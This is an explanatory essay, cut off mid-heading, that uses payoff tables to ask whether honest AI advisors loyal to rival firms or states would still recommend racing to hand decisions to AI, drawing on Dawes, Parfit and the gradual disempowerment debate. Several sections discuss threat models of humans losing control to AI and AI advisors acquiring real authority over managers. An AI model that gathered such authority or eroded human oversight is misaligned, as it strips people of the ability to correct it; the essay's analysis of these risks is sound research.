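# Why honest advice to each player in a social dilemma still recommends defection

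## Social dilemmas, loyal advisors and the question about AI

In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) defined a social dilemma by two conditions. Each individual receives a higher payoff for the selfish choice (defecting) than for the public-spirited one (cooperating), no matter what the others choose, yet every individual receives less if all defect than if all cooperate.

Dawes gives everyday examples of social dilemmas. During pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, officials asked residents to cycle or walk. One car adds next to nothing to the smog, so each resident does better by driving than by cycling in the other drivers' exhaust. But when everyone drives, everyone breathes worse air than if all had cycled. In another example, junior academics publish every mediocre article they can because the committees that judge them don't read the articles. This produces many dubious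 findings, and a respectable candidate now needs 10 or 15 articles within five years of the doctorate.

Suppose each driver in Eugene could get advice from a well-informed friend who cared only about that driver's own good. The friend would know exactly how little one car adds to the smog. It is not at all clear that such advice would make the air any cleaner, and the same doubt applies when firms and governments ask an AI system how quickly they should hand decisions over to AI.

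### Two firms and four outcomes

Two rival firms, A and B, sell the same service. Each must choose who will make certain decisions, such as which loan applications to approve. A firm can hold back, keeping humans in charge and going slower, or it can race, handing the decisions to AI at full speed. Each firm chooses once, before seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with A's number first in each cell.

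| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hold back, each earns 3, because they compete on equal terms and people in both firms still understand what their firm is doing and can correct it. If A races while B holds back, A is quicker and cheaper and takes most of B's customers, so A earns 5 and B earns 0. The top right cell shows the same outcome with the firms swapped. If both race, each earns 1, because each keeps roughly the customers it had and both have given up human control for very little.

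Game theorists label these payoffs T for the temptation to race alone (5), R for the reward of joint restraint (3), P for the punishment of joint racing (1) and S for the sucker's payoff of holding back alone (0). A symmetric two-player game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried such a game on two colleagues in 1950, and that the mathematician Albert Tucker later made up a story about two prisoners to explain it. The numbers are a convention, and the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses the same four in a card game with a banker.

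A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A's best reply is therefore to race in both cases. A choice that is best whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. Racing is dominant for A and, since the table is symmetric, for B as well. A doesn't need to guess what B will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs.

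A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Joint racing is the only one in this game. If both firms hold back, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. If only one races, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too. If both race, a firm that switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

One outcome is better for everyone than another if each player gets more in it. Joint restraint is better for everyone than joint racing, since both firms get 3 instead of 1. A racing alone is not better for everyone than joint racing, because B gets 0 instead of 1. Joint racing is the only outcome that both firms would want to leave together, and also the only one that neither firm would leave on its own.

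*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition of a social dilemma than Dawes's. The best joint outcome must have a larger sum of payoffs than the equilibrium, as it does in the table (6 against 2). Defecting must give a player a higher payoff than cooperating when the others cooperate, whereas Dawes requires this whatever the others do. The looser definition includes some versions of chicken, a game in which a player who faces a racer does better to give way. The stricter definition matters for advice because an advisor can recommend a strategy without guessing what rivals will do only if that strategy is dominant.

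The same work shows that a situation can look like a social dilemma without being one. Duque and colleagues studied InvestESG, a computer simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. With the original settings, the spending had too little effect on the climate to create much of a dilemma. Companies pursuing their own profit did about as well in total as any companies could have done, and investors who cared almost only about environmental scores didn't change the outcome. A real dilemma appeared when the researchers made the spending 70 times as effective. Whether two AI firms face a dilemma also depends on the payoffs, which the table above assumes.

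Dawes separated external payoffs, such as money, from everything else that people value. Most people would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, and many vote although one ballot almost never decides an election. A table of profits can therefore show a dilemma that the people concerned do not face. Suppose the boards of both firms care about human control for its own sake, and that keeping it is worth 3 extra points to each. Holding back then gives a firm 6 points if its rival holds back and 3 if its rival races, while racing still gives 5 and 1. Holding back is now dominant, so there is no dilemma. The 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the running example must therefore already include everything the firms care about. The firms need not be greedy, though. Two hospitals that each think only of their own patients could face the same payoffs.

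A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. The two firms might start out like those students, each having worked out the table in private. A joint press conference would make the table common knowledge, but it would not change either firm's best choice, because racing was already dominant for a firm that knew only its own payoffs.

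Knowledge of the rival does matter, however, if one payoff changes. Suppose B earns only 2 from racing alone, perhaps because it lacks the staff to serve A's customers. B now does better to hold back if A holds back (3 against 2) and to race if A races (1 against 0), so it has no dominant strategy. But if B knows A's payoffs, and knows that A does what is best for A, it can predict that A will race. This time B races because of what it knows about its rival, and each firm ends up with 1.

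### What makes an advisor loyal

The principal is the person, firm or state that an advisor serves. A loyal advisor tells its principal the truth and recommends what best serves that principal's own goals. We also assume that the advisor knows the payoffs and as much about the rivals as anyone could. A's advisor serves only A, so if A's board cares about B's employees or the public, the advisor gives that concern only the weight the board gives it.

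This demanding standard rules out some easy explanations of why advice might fail. One is flattery. If A's managers are proud of their AI programme, a flatterer praises it, whereas a loyal advisor reports that both firms are heading for a payoff of 1 each when they could have had 3. The standard also rules out well-meant lies. An advisor that exaggerated the dangers of AI to make A hold back might conceivably do the world a service, but it would still be deceiving its principal, and if B raced anyway, A would earn 0 instead of 1.

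A neutral umpire who gives both firms equal weight would look at the table and tell both to hold back. A's advisor sees the same table and can fully agree that this outcome is better, but A asked what A should do, and A controls only its own row.

An agent acts in the principal's place, while an advisor leaves the choice to the principal. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), delegating to an autonomous agent seems to work as a form of commitment, because it stops participants from changing course mid-game out of anger or alarm at what others have done. Advice doesn't commit the principal in this way, since the principal can ignore it at any moment.

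In an actual company, the distinction between advisor and agent is less clear. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which deals with AI systems that support managers' decisions, borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still formally approve every decision. An advisor that nobody ever overrules is therefore effectively an agent, and a firm that consults one about how much authority to give AI may already have given it a good deal.

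### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how such handovers could slowly lead to catastrophe. This route requires neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor a system that turns on its makers, though many accounts of AI catastrophe involve one or the other. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reason to keep people reasonably content. That reason weakens once AI does the work and the thinking more cheaply. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but they have less leverage because firms and states no longer need as much from them.

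This can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps slow human managers loses business to one that replaces them with AI. A state that insists on human officials falls behind its rivals, and a person who refuses AI help does worse than a neighbour who accepts it. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it. Losses of human influence in one area also contribute to losses in another, as when firms that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to shape the laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could end in a loss of human influence that they class as an existential catastrophe because it would be permanent.

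*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economic part of the thesis is unconvincing as stated. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader expected some humans to gain power rather than all humans to lose it, because shareholders who own AI-run companies would receive most of the surplus. That is a fair point about who loses, but it offers little reassurance to most people without shares.

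Another objection in that discussion assumes that engineers learn to make each AI system do what its own user intends, at little extra cost. Because people do not want bad things to happen to them, they will ask their AI what is coming, learn that it is bad, and ask what they can do about it. The AI's answer may include new ways to coordinate with others. The commenter who made this argument only half believed it, and countered it with a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not supply the wisdom they lack.

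That reply blames the people who receive the advice. The example of the two firms suggests a different worry, because neither firm is foolish and both understand the payoff table. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* wondered whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get an AI aligned to them, or expect people to lose their influence even if everyone did. People dispute whether such personal AI representatives could work, but we can assume for the sake of argument that every firm, state and citizen has an advisor that tells the truth, knows the payoffs and serves no one else. Would the handovers then stop?

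## The argument that each advisor should recommend defection

Loyal advice to the two firms in the table would not stop the handovers. The argument for this has five premises, stated here for firm A and its advisor.

1. Racing is best for A whatever B does.
2. B's choice does not depend on the advice that A receives.
3. The advisor serves A's goals as they are.
4. A can only hold back or race, and the advisor cannot add moves or change the payoffs.
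5. Nobody can respond later to what A does now.

Suppose the advisor thinks B will race with probability q. B's choice does not depend on the advice, so q is the same whichever move the advisor recommends. A can expect 3(1 − q) points from holding back and 5(1 − q) + q from racing, so racing is better by 2 − q points. That difference ranges from 2 if B is certain to hold back to 1 if B is certain to race. No later response can cancel this advantage, and the points already include everything A cares about. Since A has only two moves, the advisor must recommend racing.

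B's advisor reasons the same way. Both firms follow the advice and get 1 each, though they could have had 3. Neither advisor has lied, miscalculated or neglected its principal.

If both firms are holding back and A switches to racing, A gains 2 points and B loses 3. If B then switches too, B gains 1 and A loses 4. Each firm gains from its own racing but loses more from its rival's. A's advisor can influence only whether A races, and A gains by racing.

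The advisor can truthfully tell A both "you should race" and "you would both be better off if you both held back", because the first compares A's two moves with B's move held fixed, while the second compares outcomes that differ in both firms' moves. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, tells a similar story. The founder of a utopian community proposes a plan, P, that assigns each member duties. A rival shows that everyone would live better if all followed another plan, P*. The founder agrees, but replies that he claimed only that each member ought to follow P. The other members are unimpressed, but Fullhart argues that the founder has not contradicted himself. A loyal advisor should still tell A both facts, since A may someday get a chance to make a deal with B.

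### Why announcing the payoffs changes nothing

If racing is dominant, each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so a joint press conference that makes the payoffs common knowledge cannot change either firm's choice.

With the general labels for the payoffs, A's expected gain from racing instead of holding back is

(1 − q)(T − R) + q(P − S).

In a prisoner's dilemma T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so the gain from defecting is positive for every q between 0 and 1. An announcement can change what A believes about B, what A believes that B believes about A, and so on, but these beliefs affect A's best choice only by changing q. Defecting is therefore A's best choice both before and after the announcement, and the same is true for B. The proof also works for more than two players, because a dominant choice is better against every combination of the others' choices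 and so against any mixture of them.

A convincing promise can even make racing more attractive. A's gain from racing is 1 if A expects B to race, but rises to 2 if B persuades A that B will hold back.

The proof assumes that A already knew its own payoffs. If A's managers wrongly believed that customers would desert a firm run by AI, they might learn otherwise from the announcement and start to race. The proof also assumes that the announcement does not change the payoffs. Customers who watch the press conference might boycott whichever firm races first, and if the boycott is large enough, racing is no longer dominant.

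### Parfit on theories that defeat themselves

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked whether cases like this refute the self-interest theory, his name for the view that it is rational for each person to do whatever is best for that person. A theory is "directly collectively self-defeating" if, whenever everyone in a group successfully follows it, each of them is certain to achieve the aims it sets less well than if none had followed it. Parfit said that the simplest cases may arise when the theory gives different people different aims, how well each person does depends partly on the others, and nobody's choice affects what the others choose.

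The word "successfully" excludes people who follow the self-interest theory badly, such as a drinker who aims at happiness and ends up miserable. The two firms have followed it perfectly and still have 1 each.

Parfit imagined an argument between a self-interested group and a group whose members all restrain themselves. The restrained group points out that it is better off, even in self-interested terms. The self-interested group replies that each restrained person is still passing up a gain, and is well off only because they happen to live among people who do the same. In the running example, a firm in a restrained pair gets 3 and could have had 5 by racing, while a firm in a racing pair gets 1 and would have had 0 by showing restraint. Parfit concluded that the restrained people together do better for each of them, but that each does worse for himself than he could.

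Parfit concluded that the self-interest theory does not fail in its own terms. It applies to everyone, but it is a theory of what is rational for one person and is not meant to be a good code for a group. Self-interested people choosing a code for schools to teach would choose some version of morality. Parfit said that the theory would then require them to "vote against itself". That is consistent, because voting on how everyone should act is a different choice from deciding how to act oneself. Parfit eventually rejected the self-interest theory, but he needed other arguments to do so.

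He also considered what happens when the prisoners' lawyers make the choice. If both lawyers put their own clients first, both clients do worse than if neither had. This happens even if the lawyers are unselfish, because each gives one client priority. The same can happen when parents put their own children first, doctors their own patients, or governments their own citizens. Two AI advisors, each loyal to its own user, would be in the same position.

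Parfit criticized a morality of special duties more strongly than he criticized self-interest. If such a morality tells parents to put their own children first, and all the children suffer as a result, it fails by a standard the parents themselves care about. Otherwise, he wrote, the duties would be like pointless rules that merely test obedience. He proposed that people stop giving priority to their own children, clients or citizens when they believe that enough others will do the same. In the table, "enough" means both advisors. If only one stops giving its client priority, that client gets 0, and if both stop, each client gets 3.

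Philosophers have contested this step. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, disputed that common-sense morality fails in its own terms, and Fullhart argues that self-defeat alone is never a reason to reject a theory about what people ought to do. Whoever is right, an advisor to either firm that adopted Parfit's revised duty would no longer be loyal in the sense defined earlier. If it persuaded A to hold back, A would get 3 instead of 5 if B also held back, and 0 instead of 1 if B did not, so A would have good reason to want a different advisor.

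### When the premises fail

So far the argument is sound, but real cases often break one of its premises.

The argument assumes that racing is best for each firm whatever its rival does. Suppose instead that joint racing causes accidents that leave each firm with −1 instead of 1. If B races, A now does better to hold back and take 0. If q is the probability that B races, racing gives A an expected 5 − 6q points and holding back gives 3 − 3q, so racing is better only if q is below two thirds. A's advisor now has to predict B's behaviour before making a recommendation, and new information about B can reverse the advice, which could not happen in the original game.

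**The rival's choice does not depend on the advice.** This premise becomes doubtful if both firms put the same question to copies of the same AI model. Suppose B's move will match A's with probability m. A can then expect 3m from holding back and 5 − 4m from racing, so holding back looks better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether A should reason this way. A's choice is good evidence of B's choice but doesn't cause it. If A's board ignored the advice and raced, B's copy would still have told B to hold back. An advisor that counts only the effects of A's choice will therefore recommend racing even when m is close to 1.

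**The advisor serves the principal's goals as they are.** A board may say it wants profit without having considered whether it would mind losing control of the firm. Parfit distinguishes the aims people have now from those they would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly. Suppose that on reflection the board would value human control at c points. Racing remains dominant if c is below 1, holding back becomes dominant if c is above 2, and between those values the best move depends on B. A good advisor would ask the board how much it values human control before recommending a move. An advisor that added the c points without asking would be replacing the board's goals with its own guess.

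Some goals also make promises useful. Suppose both boards care enough about keeping their word that they would hold back after promising to, even though racing would earn them more, and each knows this about the other. Each can then promise to hold back on condition that the other promises too. Without A's promise there is no agreement and both firms race, so A's advisor should recommend making it. If A's board cares about humanity enough to count every firm's points equally, its advisor should recommend holding back, because this raises the firms' total from 5 to 6 if B holds back and from 2 to 5 if B races.

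**The advice is about a choice within the given game.** If the firms could sign a binding contract that fined either of them 3 points for racing, A's advisor should recommend signing it, because holding back would then be dominant and both firms would get 3. A mediator that acted for both firms could also change the game, as could an engineer who found a way to hand over decisions at full speed while letting people take them back at any time. A loyal advisor should look for such options, even if A's managers asked only how fast to go. If there are none, it can only recommend one of the original two moves.

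**Nobody can respond later.** In the earlier variant, B earns only 2 from racing alone, so its best reply is to copy A. When each firm chose without seeing the other's choice, each got 1. If B can see A's choice before making its own, A's advisor should recommend holding back, because B will then hold back too and A will get 3. Visibility alone isn't enough, because with the original payoffs B would see A hold back and race anyway, earning 5 instead of 3.

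Parfit discussed the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which people often describe as a prisoner's dilemma. He thought the description might fit secret weapons research, where each side has to choose before it knows what the other has done. He doubted that it fitted production and deployment, which the other side can observe. The two countries also faced such decisions repeatedly, which can make restraint advantageous.

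For this reason Parfit thought true two-player dilemmas were rare, and he had similar doubts about small groups of nations or companies, whose members can influence one another. He thought dilemmas among very large numbers of people were common, because one person's choice hardly ever affects what most of the others do. If he was right, the argument applies better to millions of workers who each hand a little more of their job to AI than to a few large AI companies that watch each other closely.

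### Would loyal AI advisors be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was the commenter who wondered what Kulveit and colleagues really doubted. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that Greenblatt had understood the claim correctly. Duvenaud wrote that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, these representatives might be unable to solve important collective problems in people's favour.

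Greenblatt was not persuaded. He expected people to ask their AIs what various ways of running companies and governments would lead to, and to choose something else if the answer was that humans would lose all power. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, and could vote accordingly. If some organisations still went wrong, well-advised people elsewhere could restrain them through the courts. Greenblatt allowed that problems that require coordination might be different. He also accepted that, in principle, everyone could seek power separately and all end up with almost none, but he didn't see a plausible way for that to happen.

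One critic in the discussion imagined two competing teams of humans and AIs, where whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that are sure to keep the humans in charge. The critic predicted that the first team would win, but that its humans would no longer be in power. The critic also thought that only asking an AI for advice would be too slow, because an AI could simulate a whole meeting in seconds while real managers took hours or weeks to decide.

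Greenblatt answered that the careful team need not be slow. If its AI is truly aligned, the AI can compete just as hard as its rival and still let people decide how to use the gains in the long run. On this view, people can keep control without making every decision themselves. Keeping control this way would put the careful team at almost no disadvantage, and it would have nearly an even chance of winning.

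Being careful is a greater disadvantage if alignment is unsolved. Greenblatt imagined that the careful company starts between three months behind its rival and three months ahead, with every lead in that range equally likely. It spends one month on safety, which gives it a 50% chance of building AI that keeps people in control. It is still ahead after the delay in a third of cases, so it wins with humans in control in a sixth of cases, compared with half if safety were guaranteed without any delay. Greenblatt thought that companies would face this disadvantage only once, and that the critic expected them to face it indefinitely.

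Most of this dispute is about whether racing is best whatever the rival does. If Greenblatt is right that firms give up little by keeping humans in control, the table's payoffs are wrong, and a loyal advisor can recommend keeping control without asking A to sacrifice anything. If keeping control means falling further behind every month, the table's payoffs are closer to correct. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't settle which is true, and neither does the critic's story, which assumes that only the more powerful team survives. Even if Greenblatt is right, only a few people might keep control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly holds that the most convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some humans.

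Greenblatt's appeal to votes and courts is a different kind of argument, because these let people change the game. But Parfit noticed that working for a political solution takes time and effort from each person, while the benefits go to everyone, so people in a large group can face a second dilemma over who will do the work. He thought this problem might be small in a well-organised democracy, where it could be enough for people to understand the original dilemma and vote. Good advisors would certainly help them understand it. Parfit was much less hopeful about dilemmas between nations, because there is no government above them to vote for. Greenblatt's proposal is therefore more convincing for a law that binds every firm in one democracy than for a race between states.

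Voters with loyal advisors may also compete with each other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Duvenaud discussed a future in which many people live on payments from the state. He expected that they could get ahead only by pressing the government to give their own group more, and that many would feel forced to become full-time activists. A loyal advisor to any one group might well recommend such activism.

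Duvenaud said the crux is whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and he was not certain of the answer. He gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also rush to commit to tough positions before the others could, or the weaker ones might refuse to share power because they feared that a complicated deal would eventually ruin them. Duvenaud wrote that "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if coordination is hard.

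Greater intelligence doesn't help the two firms while the payoff table stays fixed, since the best reply is already obvious. It can help them only if they use it to find affordable ways to change the game, and it may also help a rival evade any agreement they make.

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (June 2025), Kulveit gives reasons for doubt that don't depend on a prisoner's dilemma. Kulveit points out that if every citizen gets a loyal AI, companies and states will surely get them too, and theirs will be stronger because they can spend more on computing. A person who sues a large company already faces better lawyers, but humans still do the company's thinking, so one clever person has a chance of outwitting it. A cheap personal AI may have no such chance against a company's best system.

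Even if all the AIs were equally capable, those belonging to one company could share information and follow a single strategy. Personal AIs would find it harder to act together because they serve people with different goals. Kulveit still thinks personal AIs are worth having, because people would be worse off if only companies and states had AI representatives. He argues that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

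The comparison with lawyers makes unequal AI power a plausible worry, but there is little direct evidence on how bargaining between strong and weak AIs would turn out. Kulveit's research group tried to test this by having various AIs negotiate with each other, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

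## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game an AI race is

The argument that each advisor should recommend racing depends on the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. These payoffs describe two firms competing for customers and don't include an accident that could hurt both firms. If a race can cause such an accident, the firms may be playing a different game, and the honest advice may change.

One such game is the stag hunt, which takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A share of the deer is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who trusts the others should stay. A hunter who expects the others to leave should go after a hare, since otherwise he will get nothing. Two firms are in a stag hunt if R is greater than T and P is greater than S. Some writers call the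 stag hunt a trust dilemma.

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each would most like to drive straight on while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both may die. T is greater than R, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but S is greater than P.

| Game | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races | Honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
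| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | Race | Do what you expect the rival to do |
| Chicken | Race | Hold back | Do the opposite of what you expect the rival to do |

Stag hunt and chicken both appeared earlier as variants of the running example. When B earned only 2 from racing alone, it had a stag hunter's payoffs, and when each firm got −1 if both raced, the firms were playing chicken.

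### Adding an accident to the running example

Let L be each firm's expected loss from accidents. If a race has a 5% chance of causing an accident that lowers each firm's payoff by 50 points, L is 2.5. Like the other payoffs, L includes only what matters to the firm, so an accident that is a disaster for the public might lower A's payoff by only 1 point.

Suppose one racer creates the whole risk and a second adds nothing to it. This might be true if the danger comes only from the most advanced AI system, whoever builds it. Both firms then lose L unless both hold back. A lone racer gets 5 − L, a firm that holds back alone gets −L, and two racing firms get 1 − L each.

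If B races, A still does better by 1 point if it races too, because the risk is there either way. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 − L by racing. So racing remains dominant while L is below 2, and the firms are still in a prisoner's dilemma. When L is above 2, they are in a stag hunt. These are the payoffs when L is 2.5:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2.5, 2.5 |
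| A races | 2.5, −2.5 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Suppose A's advisor thinks B will hold back with probability p. A's expected payoff is 3p − 2.5(1 − p) from holding back and 2.5p − 1.5(1 − p) from racing, so holding back is at least as good when p is 2/3 or more. An advisor who has no idea what B will do, and so puts p at one half, should tell A to race.

For any L above 2, the threshold is 1/(L − 1). It is one half when L is 3 and one tenth when L is 11, but it never reaches zero. If B were certain to race, A should not hold back even if the expected loss were 1,000 points, because B would already have created the danger and A would lose its customers as well.

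The stag hunt has two equilibria in which both firms make the same choice. Both hold back and get 3 if their advisors expect restraint, and both race and get −1.5 if their advisors expect racing, so each advisor's forecast is correct. A joint press conference, which was useless in the prisoner's dilemma, could help here. Each firm may be racing only because it suspects that the other hasn't noticed the danger, and discussing it publicly could raise p above 2/3 for both. The press conference might still fail, because racing remains the best reply for a firm that is still suspicious.

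Now suppose instead that each racer adds L to the loss, perhaps because each firm's own systems can cause an accident that spreads to the other. One racer costs both firms L, and two racers cost them 2L. If B holds back, A gains by racing when L is below 2, as before. If B races, A gets −L by holding back and 1 − 2L by racing, so racing is better only when L is below 1. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 1 and in chicken when L is between 1 and 2. Above 2, holding back is dominant, and two loyal advisors would end the race without any agreement. The chicken payoffs when L is 1.5 are:

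| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1.5, 3.5 |
| A races | 3.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

In two equilibria, one firm races and the other gives way, and each firm wants to be the racer. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each firm chooses at random. If B holds back with probability 1/2, A expects 0.75 from either move, so it has no reason to change its own odds. Both race at once a quarter of the time. They would do better if both held back, but a common source could at least keep them from both racing by telling one to race and the other to give way.

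We can combine the two versions by letting M be the extra loss a second racer causes. M was 0 in the stag hunt example and L in the chicken example. A gains 2 − L by racing if B holds back, and 1 − M by racing if B races.

| | M below 1 | M above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L below 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| L above 2 | Stag hunt | Holding back is dominant |

An advisor therefore needs to know more than how dangerous an AI race is. If L is 2.5, the firms are in a stag hunt when M is 0 but have no dilemma when M is 2.5. The advice to a firm whose rival is certain to race depends only on M.

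### Which game people say they are in

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. They thought the assumptions that might lead a state to race also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. In the terms used here, L is above 2.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China, but neither state can choose it alone. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational for a state that expects it from the other; otherwise racing is. Restraint is rational regardless of what the other state does only if M is also above 1.

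*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the heads of two leading AI companies speaking at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. Fudenberg and Koh take this to mean that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. In their own model of a race, firms have the same preferences once the risk is high enough.

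These remarks fit a stag hunt, but they don't prove that the companies are in one, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. The two games differ in whether a firm would still hold back if it could race alone without repercussions, and neither answer clearly covers that case. Talk is also weak evidence because in all three games a firm gains when its rival holds back, so even a firm that intends to race has a reason to sound willing to pause.

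In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They stated that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

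Firms are under pressure not to stop alone in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but they need different tools in each. In a stag hunt, reliable inspection could be enough, because a firm that knows its rival is holding back wants to hold back too. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection would only make racing more attractive, so the firms would need penalties as well. Schulman's hope for common knowledge also makes more sense in a stag hunt.

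Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, describes AI developers as playing a game of chicken well past the point of prudence, and thinks the advantage from defecting could be tremendous. That would make T, the payoff for racing alone, large, but the game is strictly chicken only if a developer would rather give way than race against a rival who is certain to race. Manheim proposes a public agreement to punish any defector by more than it gained from defecting. In the chicken table, a lone racer gains only 0.5, so a certain penalty of 0.6 for racing alone would make holding back dominant. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the penalty would have to exceed 2 to deter a firm from racing alone, and even then the game would become a stag hunt, because two firms that raced together would both escape the penalty.

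### Should a company stop if its rivals won't?

In the autumn of 2026, several writers argued over what a company should do if it fears an AI disaster but expects its rivals to keep developing AI. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) criticised a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that companies that take the danger seriously must stop, their employees must quit, and countries must restrict AI, whatever anyone else does. Alexander objected that it includes no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

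Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that he hopes would last for decades. In his fallback, Plan C, the most safety-minded companies agree to pause together if they are ahead of the rest, for as long as their lead lasts. Two companies with a joint lead of two months would spend that time working on safety with AI that is close to superintelligence, and release the result just before their rivals caught up. Nobody can carry out Plan C if the safety-minded companies have already stopped.

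Plan C assumes that a careful company makes the race safer by staying in it, so M is negative. Suppose B is careless, and everyone would lose 6 points if it raced alone. If A stops, it gets −6. If A stays in the race and its safety work cuts the loss to 4, A gets 1 − 4 = −3 and should keep racing. But if A's presence makes B hurry and raises the loss to 8, A gets 1 − 8 = −7 and should stop. A and its critics can therefore disagree about whether A should stop, even if they agree that the race is terrible and that a joint pause would be best.

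No one has measured M well, but people inside the industry recognise that it could go either way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices spread to others. When new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He thinks this is a poor bargain because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

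In an earlier reply, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted what he called Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and people should prepare for that. But he denied that calls to stop must damage the fallback plan. He thought extreme calls might, but reasonable ones would probably help both plans. He also argued that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. If a company's board refuses on principle to take part in such a project, a loyal advisor has to count that refusal among the board's goals, and it can outweigh the 1 point A gains by joining the race.

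In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to the belief that one's own side is the careful one. He thought Plan C was basically the same as a much cruder nationalist case for winning the AI race, since in both the good people accelerate to stay ahead of the bad ones. If rival companies A and B both reason this way, each believing that its own racing reduces the danger, each will race and blame the other for making it necessary. They cannot both be the more careful company, so a fully informed advisor would have to tell at least one of them that it is wrong, though a real advisor may not know which.

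Alexander answered that his first choice had always been a mutual pause, and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one, but saw no reason why the better side should then surrender, just as no country should give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offers other comparisons. In one, a drug cartel in Mexico is preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartel and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartel should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

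A government that can stop both groups should do so, but that doesn't settle what the citizens should do if nobody can stop the cartel. Pace also imagines an employee whose safety company has started to build a doomsday device because it considers itself more responsible than its competitor. This employee faces a choice like A's, and the right choice depends on whether the company makes the device less likely to go off and whether the employee would refuse to help build one regardless.

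### Pauses that end if nobody follows

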